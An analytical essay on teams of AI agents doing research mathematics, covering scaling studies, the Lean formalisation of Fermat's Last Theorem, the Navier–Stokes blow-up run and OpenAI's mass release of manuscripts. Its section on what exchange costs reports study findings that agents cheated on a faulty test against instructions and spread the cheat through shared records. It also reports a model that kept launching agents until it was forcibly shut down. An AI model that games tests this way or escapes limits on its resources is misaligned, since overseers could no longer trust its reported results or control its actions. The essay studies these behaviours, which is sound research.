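Strict checking is another reason to expect mathematics to be different. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Whatever its starting point, the group's accuracy moves towards *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the limit is 75%, so discussion makes a group that starts at 85% less accurate. A strict checker such as Lean can bring *b* close to zero, since agents have little reason to abandon a lemma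 that has passed, and the limit then rises to nearly 100%. Most of the unfavourable studies used questions for which the agents had no such checker.

### Which tasks suit a group

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team and gave both sides the same maximum number of working steps.

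| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Tasks on the command line | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read official filings while another followed the news and a third studied the company's operations. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams whose members worked without any contact did worst, scoring 17.0%.

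Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the relative change was −0.3%, but results ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a statistical model that explains only a little over a third of the variation in new cases. The teams had at most four agents, all running on models from 2025.

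Giving teams and single agents equal steps didn't equalize their token use either. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from the extra tokens. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, since the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

A result from software verification is closer to mathematics. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs work. The agents divide each goal into smaller goals and share the results. Giving all the model calls to one such team worked better than splitting them between two teams, up to about 1,200 calls. For an agent that worked in sequence, running a second copy became more effective after about 22 calls. This is roughly what the example of the ten lemmas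 would predict, because a system that can keep and reuse checked pieces should continue for much longer before starting again.

### Groups on research mathematics

The AI co-mathematician has the most impressive score, solving 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on, scored 19% on its own. The 23 include three that no system previously tested by Epoch AI had solved.

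The AI co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem, whereas Epoch AI normally limits how many tokens a model may use. On a separate internal test, it solved a problem about tilings by turning it into a logic puzzle and running existing software on it, while the plain models tried to reason the answer out. A single agent with the same tools might have done that too. On another problem, reviewer agents caught errors much like those the plain models had made, which is better evidence for the value of the group. Measuring how much the organisation contributed would require giving Gemini the same tools and the same number of tokens, then letting it try repeatedly.

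In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a challenge made up of ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but never made the proofs public. In their own tests, they gave each public model one try. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, public models proved two of the ten. Over the following week, outside groups solved one more using scaffolds in which several models checked each other's work. Google and OpenAI solved eight at least partially.

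A better model seems to have mattered more here than a better scaffold. OpenAI's model, which was still in training, solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI's staff also gave it some guidance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. We also don't know whether the outside groups solved their extra problem because agents exchanged results, since these groups made more than the single attempt used in the original tests.

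The organisers ran the next round themselves, with ten new problems, no human help and about 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem, cost $117 in total. Two university teams' scaffolds, built mainly or entirely on the same model, cost $3,186 and $4,799. The organisers concluded that scaffolds can improve the quality of the mathematics, but at a substantial price. The same money would have paid for about 27 or 41 runs of the plain model on every problem, but nobody tried this, and it would have required a way to pick out the best proof. Extra spending did not always help, as one scaffold used $951 on a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress.

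### Dividing a known proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete version in Lean. The argument was already known, so Anthropic's agents had to turn it, and much of the mathematics behind it, into code.

Such work is unusually easy to divide. Once a team has fixed the exact statement of a lemma, one agent can use it while another is still proving it. This removes much of the waiting that, under Amdahl's law, limits the speedup from adding agents. Agents still do some searching, because one may need many tries to write a proof that Lean accepts, but the overall route is known from the start.

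The September project took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. They used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of code. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The team then moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of statements. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready for work. Each statement had its own file, so the agents didn't overwrite each other's work.

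Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. The run took 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

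That is about nine times faster, but the number of agents was only one of several changes. The model was newer, and Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas the first project had already proved. Much of the planning was therefore done before the run began.

The token counts give a hint about efficiency. The large team wrote about three times as many tokens per hour as the small one. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, the large team had more than ten times as many agents, so its average agent wrote less than a third as fast. Agents may have been waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish checking. The rerun shows that 1,000 agents can keep a project in order with ordinary tools once they have a good list of milestones, but not whether 100 agents would have taken much longer.

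### A crowd of rival agents

EinsteinArena's best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but any valid arrangement gives a lower bound. The highest known bound was 582 in 1980, 592 in 2022 and 593 in 2025, set by AlphaEvolve. It rose to 604 in the spring of 2026.

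*How a Crowd of Anonymous AI Agents Broke a 40-Year Math Record* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the researchers' paper, describes how agents started with arrangements of 594 slightly overlapping spheres, which a program scored by adding up the overlaps. Two agents, CHRONOS and Gradient, spent weeks making small improvements. Then a group called the alpha omega agents cut the overlap about a hundredfold by switching to a different kind of arrangement.

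An agent named KawaiiCorgi next replaced the scoring formula with a smoother one that an algorithm from 1982 could handle, and the remaining error fell by 40 orders of magnitude. KawaiiCorgi also noticed that the numbers describing the angles between the spheres were almost exactly whole numbers. It rounded them and checked the result in exact arithmetic, which turned the approximation into a proof that 594 spheres fit.

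The forum helped preserve what a leaderboard leaves out, such as failed approaches and the reasons they failed. About a third of the posts on this problem discussed the structure of the arrangements, and about a quarter announced scores. KawaiiCorgi's new method also worked on a kind of arrangement that other agents seem to have found first. The platform doesn't record who copied from whom, so the researchers inferred this from similarities between submissions.

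The independent agents reached 594 spheres, one more than the old record. The researchers then used their own agents to build on that solution and add ten more. The independent agents' owners are anonymous, so some of the agents may have had help from mathematicians. There was also no comparison group with the same computing power but no forum. The case is a good argument that public partial results are useful, but it can't show how much the conversation added.

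People have also pooled agents to cover more problems. Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, a group of volunteers used their AI subscriptions to work on open problems in mathematics, an effort Tom's Guide covered in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*. Volunteers who divide up a long list need to share little more than the list, so a total like this is mainly evidence of breadth.

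### What exchange costs

Agents in a group duplicate some of each other's work. Kim and colleagues put the overlap between team members at 41% to 50%, although they define it in one place as repeated subtasks and in another as similarity between outputs. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, each extra agent increased the number of tokens the others used. A larger team can still be worth the money. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 agents wrote a working 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. But a group does not always stop growing on its own. When Armstrong and colleagues told a model that it could use any number of agents, it kept launching new ones for hours, until they forcibly shut it down.

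Exchange can also make agents more alike, which weakens the main reason for having many of them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares simulated populations of 100 and 500 agents. In one design, the larger population scored only 0.2 points higher for realism, and a measure of diversity was 33.3%, down from 43.2% in the smaller one. A design that preserved more of the agents' differences kept diversity at 56.9% with 500 agents and gained 2.4 points in realism. The loss of diversity therefore depends partly on how agents share what they know.

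Mistakes and bad habits spread through the same channels as good ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test was faulty, and a program could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

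Some cheating began without any example, since 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, team members with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68 cases.

Cheating spread among the agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly all were labeled "rejected" in the record, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one there cheated too. Agents seem to learn from an accepted cheat both how to cheat and that it is allowed, and they can still learn the method from a rejected one.

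Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, but only 12% were when honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test.

The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted.

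For agents working in Lean, the nearest equivalent is a loophole in a formal statement. Once one agent exploits it, the others can find the proof in the shared store. Deleting the proof may be safer than marking it as rejected, but deletion conflicts with the usual advice to record failures so that other agents can avoid dead ends.

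## The Navier–Stokes proof by about 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes run had about ten times as many agents working at once as Anthropic's 1,000-agent rerun of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its agents had no known proof to follow. Nearly all public information about the run comes from OpenAI, which has disclosed the order of events, a few totals and some of its staff's decisions. This is enough to see roughly where agents shared results and where people stepped in.

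### The version that OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. They describe how pressure, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), the fluid's own movement and outside forces change the velocity at each point. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, while the fluid's movement can concentrate them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks in its velocity, must stay smooth. If the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, the flow "blows up". No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up means the equations have stopped describing the fluid.

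The official description of the prize problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it:

- A: with no outside force, a smooth flow in unlimited space always stays smooth.
- B: the same is true of flows that repeat in every direction, like a three-dimensional wallpaper pattern.
- C: in unlimited space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
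- D: the same can happen in a repeating flow.

OpenAI's agents proved C, and their construction also gives D. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it in a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's speed then grows without limit near one point, although the total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Statement C allows a force and A doesn't, so the September proof left A open. Removing the force won't turn the proof into a disproof of A. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, showed that in a construction of this type the force cannot vanish near the point of blow-up. Near that point, the centre of the flow is perfectly symmetrical about an axis. Without a force, the velocity would be so regular that its values in one small region would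 determine it everywhere nearby, and the symmetry at the centre would extend to the surrounding flow. Constantin and colleagues then proved that a fully symmetrical flow of this kind doesn't blow up.

However, Lei and Ren (2026) show in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid starts out moving in a suitable way. They also note that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related equations at the same time as OpenAI, have since announced a blow-up with no force. If that result covers the flows in statement A, then A is false, and any agents that OpenAI told to prove it could not have succeeded, however many there were.

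### How the proof works

Anyone can make a flow satisfy the equations by choosing the flow first and then calculating the outside force that would produce it. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. The agents used a shrinking vortex, in which fluid spirals in towards an axis, speeds up and escapes upward and downward. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the core of the vortex changes roughly like this:

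radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h)

Here *h* is a constant between 0 and 1/100. The core's volume is proportional to the square of the radius times the height. Multiplying this by the square of the speed gives a kinetic energy proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero even as the speed goes to infinity. If *h* is 1/200 and τ falls by a factor of a million, the core becomes 1,000 times narrower, its fluid moves about 1,070 times faster, and its energy drops by a factor of about 800.

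The core has to join the calmer fluid around it, and in the ring between them the forces don't balance. An external force that made up the difference would become infinite, which statement C doesn't allow. So the proof adds waves to the ring. The shear there (the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid) makes the waves grow, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force. The proof uses two families of waves because the cancellation has to work in two directions, around the axis and along it. A long series of corrections then removes the remaining errors.

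OpenAI's manuscript is 166 pages long, according to *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren's earlier explanation of the construction. Their simplified proof keeps two ideas from the manuscript, the pair of wave families and a way to adjust part of the vortex without disturbing the rest. It drops three stages of the original and replaces much of the step-by-step correction with equations that determine many corrections together. Much of the manuscript was therefore one of several ways to carry out a few central ideas. But a proof that is easy to shorten may still have been hard to find, so the simplification is weak evidence about how many agents the search needed.

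### The run in order

OpenAI had been training its new model since August 28. On Tuesday, September 1, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

The table follows the order in which OpenAI describes the work, though the company gives no times for the middle steps.

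| Step | What it mainly was |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sets agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones | human decision |
| Staff give different versions of each problem to different groups | human decision that created separate attempts |
| Nearly 100 agents solve the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours | exchange within a group |
| Staff move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution | human decision; exchange between groups |
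| Staff switch the agents to a further-trained version of the model | human decision |
| Groups try different approaches, with encouragement from staff | separate attempts by groups; exchange within each |
| Staff use Codex to collect useful findings and prompt the groups with them | exchange between groups, arranged by people |
| One group finds the proof, about 88 hours after the first launch | exchange within a group |
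| GPT-6 Astra writes and checks the Lean version in another 17 hours | checking |

The rumour affected how much OpenAI spent and when. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release. But even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful, because it suggests that the problem can be solved. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing about an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone with agents to find it. The Navier–Stokes rumour was wrong in its details, since the pair had solved a related problem, but it still helped prompt a search that cost millions of dollars.

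#### Different groups, different statements

The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own groups. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. This was a sensible precaution because copies of one model tend to fail together. A group trying to prove that every flow stays smooth has little reason to spend days designing a vortex that does not stay smooth.

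In the formula for separate attempts, *k* would be closer to the number of groups than to 10,000. OpenAI doesn't say how many groups there were. Even the groups stopped being separate once staff began passing findings between them.

#### The Euler proof

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Whether their smooth solutions can break down was also a famous open problem, but OpenAI had put it on its list of "easier" problems. The agents answered it with a 57-page proof, which surprised the company. The proof needs no outside force, so in this respect it is stronger than the Navier–Stokes result that followed.

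OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* begins with a smooth flow and adds a small wave. Shear in the flow amplifies the wave until it has a strong shear of its own. That shear amplifies another, more concentrated wave, and the process repeats infinitely many times. Each wave starts out so weak that the starting flow is smooth even with all of them included. Within a finite time, however, the rate at which velocity changes from point to point grows without limit.

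Viscosity damps short waves most strongly, so this cascade does not carry over directly to Navier–Stokes. In the Navier–Stokes proof, the blow-up happens in the vortex, and the waves help by cancelling the infinite part of the force. But both proofs use waves that grow by drawing on the surrounding shear, and both manuscripts cite the same older research on how such waves develop. The Euler proof may well have given the agents a technique but not an overall strategy. OpenAI doesn't say which parts of the Euler proof the agents used, and the introduction to the Navier–Stokes manuscript doesn't mention it.

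#### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

After the Euler result, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They treated one success as evidence of where the next was likely, rather than dividing resources equally among the problems. This decision affected both how many agents worked on Navier–Stokes and what material they started from.

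Even if the Euler agents were among the first to start, they finished around hour 50 of the 88, so this last phase, from the Euler proof to the Navier–Stokes proof, lasted at most about 38 hours. Some groups had already been working on Navier–Stokes for two days when the Euler proof was finished, and the winning group may have been one of them.

The change of model makes the run harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say when it switched models or how much better the newer version was. If the difference was large, some of the apparent effect of a bigger group may have come from each agent succeeding more often.

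#### Passing findings between groups

OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts told The New York Times that the staff's role at this stage was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and the group that found the proof had received such guidance. By OpenAI's account, people helped here by choosing what to pass between groups and when, not by adding new mathematics. It is unclear how much of the choosing they did, because Codex consolidated the results and the company doesn't say how closely anyone checked Codex's choices.

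#### The Lean version

The agents found the proof on Saturday, September 5. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model that OpenAI describes as significantly less capable than the one behind the proof, formalised it in Lean. The search and the formalisation together took about 105 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) thought the formalisation deserved more attention, because producing a formal proof had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious".

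### Tokens, messages and money

The figures for the other problems are the difference between OpenAI's total for all the problems and its total for Navier–Stokes. The prices in the table use Willison's calculation, which works out at $50 per million output tokens.

| | Navier–Stokes | Other problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 170 billion | 300 billion |
| Messages | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 4.9 million |
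| Tokens written per message sent | 48,000 | 77,000 | 61,000 |
| Value at GPT-6 Astra's public price | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $15 million |

More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced the Euler result but no solution to any of the other five open Millennium problems. It doesn't say whether it counted the tokens spent on Euler under Navier–Stokes or under the other problems.

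Dividing the Navier–Stokes totals by 10,000 agents gives

130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

2.7 million ÷ 10,000 = 270 messages per agent

An average agent that worked for the full 88 hours would write about 41 tokens a second and send a message every 20 minutes. Its 13 million tokens fall within the range of 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimate for an entire October result.

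These averages may not be close to what any actual agent wrote. The winning group had "on the order of 10,000" agents running at once. If some stopped and others replaced them, the total number was larger and the average agent wrote less. The 130 billion tokens may also include output from groups that worked on Navier–Stokes without solving it. But the number of agents probably rose after the Euler result, and if the group was much smaller before that, its early members may have written far more than 13 million tokens each. A few agents may also have done most of the useful work while thousands tested ideas that failed.

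The message rate is slightly more informative. Agents on Navier–Stokes sent one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, compared with one for every 77,000 on the other problems, or about 1.6 times as many messages for the same amount of writing. Communication may have mattered more on Navier–Stokes, or agents in larger groups may just have more agents to write to.

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million. The table's estimate of $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes, or about $650 per agent, is consistent with both. But it is based on the public price of Astra rather than on OpenAI's own costs. It may be too low, because it assumes that the internal model costs the same to run as Astra, and a more capable model may cost more. It also leaves out the text that agents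 read, such as messages, papers and their own earlier notes, which can far exceed what they write. On the other hand, the public price presumably includes a profit, which would make the estimate too high. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

OpenAI gives no token count for the Euler proof, but we can estimate it roughly. A hundred agents working for 50 hours make 5,000 agent-hours. Assuming they wrote as fast as the average Navier–Stokes agent, they used 0.7 billion tokens if all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for 88 hours, or 1.7 billion if those agents ran only for the last 38. At Astra's price, that would cost between $37,000 and $86,000, roughly a hundredth of the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof.

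### What OpenAI has not reported

On September 3, while the agents were still working, Terence Tao published a case study on how an AI solution to this problem could damage mathematics. In the scenario, as eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises it, a company uses enormous computing power to run the whole search internally and keeps the process hidden. The problem is technically solved, but mathematics gains almost nothing.

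OpenAI published a readable proof, and within three months other mathematicians had explained it, simplified it and found limits on what its method can do. But most of the search that produced the proof is still not public. Although OpenAI offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster its prompts, the public announcement includes neither the prompts nor the agents' messages.

It also doesn't give the number of groups that worked on Navier–Stokes and failed. If one group in three succeeded, the approach was fairly reliable, but if only one in fifty did, OpenAI was lucky or needed all fifty. The count would be most useful with a record of which groups had the Euler proof, because comparing groups with and without that proof would show how much it helped.

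The contributions of individual agents are also unknown. One agent may have come up with the idea of the vortex while thousands of others worked out the details, or the idea may have grown from many partial results. The 2.7 million messages could help settle this if someone traced each main step of the proof back to the agent that first proposed it. That would be laborious even with AI help, since agents can find the same idea independently or pick it up from a prompt that Codex wrote.

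It is even harder to tell whether a smaller group would have succeeded. At the same pace, 100 agents would need about a year to write 130 billion tokens. They might need far fewer tokens, because a large group duplicates work and follows many approaches that fail. About 100 agents running this model solved a famous problem about fluids, the Euler problem, in two days. But that was a different problem, so it doesn't show that 100 would have been enough for Navier–Stokes.

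OpenAI has not reported rerunning the work with fewer agents, without the Euler proof, or without the prompts passed between groups. The follow-up papers by Lei and Ren and by Constantin and colleagues analyse the mathematics, which doesn't require access to the agents. A fair rerun would require the September versions of the model and a copy of the internet from before September 8. Training data collected later may include the proof.

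## Results from one agent and one prompt

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its announcement links to the Navier–Stokes page when it mentions the model, so this was probably the same internal model or a later version. But the work was organised very differently. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's contrast between the 10,000 agents used in September and the single agent, given one prompt, that OpenAI credits with almost all of the new results.

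Each of the 372 "problems" is a group of related papers, about two on average. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions for about 234 of the groups (63%) and special cases for another 27%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the groups closest to computer science, lists a faster way to multiply matrices and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. AI models ranked open problems in mathematics by importance, and the release covers 90 of the top 500.

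### What "one agent, one prompt" leaves open

The average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result measures computing, so it doesn't mean that one agent wrote for three hours. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged 41 tokens a second if they all ran for 88 hours. At that pace, one agent would write about 440,000 tokens in three hours, but Leech and colleagues estimate 1 to 20 million tokens. If they are right, the October agents either wrote much faster or followed several lines of thought at once. OpenAI has described earlier Pro models as working in parallel, so a single "agent" may include a small search.

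If an agent received only one prompt, nobody stepped in later to correct it, but the prompt itself could still have included help, such as a known method or a hint about which approach to try. The ten results with published prompts also come with summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the attempts. A summary can explain the idea behind a proof but leave out most of the failed approaches, which would show how much searching the agent did.

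The best-known result did not come from the standard procedure, according to the repository's notes. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The zeros that matter for prime numbers all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, says that it is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver of the range from 0 to 1, and that sliver narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new 199-page paper shows that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

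If the three-hour average covers all 372 results, together they used about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so the zeta result used at most that much. At the top of Leech and colleagues' range, 1,100 hours is about 7 billion tokens, or less than 6% of the Navier–Stokes total. This limit doesn't apply if OpenAI left the zeta result out of the average.

The agents may not have worked in isolation either. One group of papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof depends on two other new results from the release, and four other papers cite the zeta result. OpenAI may have given some agents the findings of earlier agents, which would make the release partly a shared store like those in the agent groups. A single agent may also have written several of the connected papers, or someone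 may have added the citations later.

### Withdrawals and Lean checks

Connected papers can also fail together. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At least one of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Fourteen more proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

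None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that about 45% of the papers have some Lean code, which is a weaker condition. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never said that the code proved more.

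For the other theorems, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the paper. This can be a lot of work when Lean's standard library lacks the definitions they need. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. Xena had no particular reason to expect problems with OpenAI's code, but noted in November that nobody had yet checked all of it systematically.

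The roughly 400 papers without Lean code depend on ordinary review. Even a good reviewer will let some mistakes through in a list this long. If about 3,600 attempts fail and 1% of them pass review, the release will contain about 36 false results. There were only three withdrawals in the first five weeks, but readers had not had time to study most of the papers.

### Comparing the budgets

Dividing the Navier–Stokes total of 130 billion output tokens by Leech and colleagues' estimate for an October result gives

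130 billion ÷ 20 million = 6,500

130 billion ÷ 1 million = 130,000

The Navier–Stokes effort used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result, but each of its agents used, on average, about as many as one October result.

| | One October result | One Navier–Stokes agent | Whole Navier–Stokes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1 to 20 million | 13 million | 130 billion |
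| Approximate cost | $100 to $1,000 | $650 | $6.5 million |

The first column covers only successes, but OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the failed attempts cost money too. If an average failure cost as much as an average success, the whole search used 4 to 80 billion tokens and cost $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. That is far less than the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof, but about 11 times the cost of a successful attempt. The true figure could be higher if the model worked longer on problems it couldn't solve, or lower if it gave up on them early.

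### A search across 4,000 problems

The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. The release is therefore also a case of mass trial, but with the trials spread across problems instead of concentrated on one.

A company can choose a problem and improve its chance of solving it by trying repeatedly. If the first success comes after thousands of failures, *p* is probably tiny, and the next problem of the same kind will be expensive too. A company that searches across many problems gets a set of results but can't choose which problems it solves. For those it solves, *p* may be high, and the model might prove the same theorem again for a few hundred dollars. But someone with a particular problem can't tell in advance whether it belongs to the 9% or the 91%.

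In medicine, a search like this would make the successes doubtful. If a company tests 4,000 useless drugs and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each, about 200 will appear to work. A correct mathematical proof, by contrast, stays correct however many other problems the model failed to solve. But the failures do affect how much we can infer about the model from a success.

They don't settle the matter, though, because very different models could produce the same 9%. Suppose the model tried each of 4,000 problems once and solved 372. The table shows what would happen on average if it tried them all once more, without access to its earlier proofs.

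| How *p* varies between problems | Solved both times | Solved only the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3% for every problem | 35 | 337 |
| 80% for 400 problems, about 1.4% for the rest | 257 | 115 |
| 100% for 372 problems, zero for the rest | 372 | 0 |

In the top row, the model was lucky on every problem it solved and could solve most of the list with enough attempts. In the bottom row, luck played no part, and more attempts would waste money. The truth is probably closer to the middle row, because problems vary so much in difficulty. OpenAI could find out by giving the 372 problems again to a version of the model that had not trained on the proofs. This would cost about $37,000 to $372,000 at Leech and colleagues' prices.

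The 9% also assumes one attempt per problem. OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics on how many problems the model attempted, which is different from how many times it tried each one. If the model had tried each problem ten times and OpenAI had kept the best proof, every result would still have come from one agent and one prompt. But if all the problems were equally hard, *p* would then be only about 1%.

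A success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had failed to solve. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another OpenAI announcement. Without a way to compare the lists, we can't tell from these rates whether the model got better or worse.

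The model seems to have done at least as well on the better-known problems as on the rest of the list. The release covers 90 of the 500 problems ranked most important, or 18%, and the rate is higher if OpenAI tried only some of the 500. This is some evidence that the 9% weren't mostly problems that nobody had tried hard to solve. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, because the ranking comes from AI models and some of the 90 are only partial solutions.

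### The Erdős problems

Google DeepMind had run a similar, smaller search in December 2025, and its report gives more information about what went wrong. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks which are still open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues describe giving 700 of the open problems to an agent built on Google's Gemini model. An AI checker reduced the answers to 212 candidates, and mathematicians graded 200 of these.

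| Verdict on the 200 graded answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Only 6.5% of the graded answers solved the intended problem, even though all had passed the AI checker. Another 50 answers were correct but solved an unintended question. A badly worded problem may have a trivial solution, which is the informal version of a loophole in a Lean statement.

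Of the 13 good answers, eight were already in the literature and five appeared to be new. So "AI settles 13 open Erdős problems" and "AI finds new solutions to 0.7% of the problems it tried" could both describe this search. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people knew about them rather than because they were hard.

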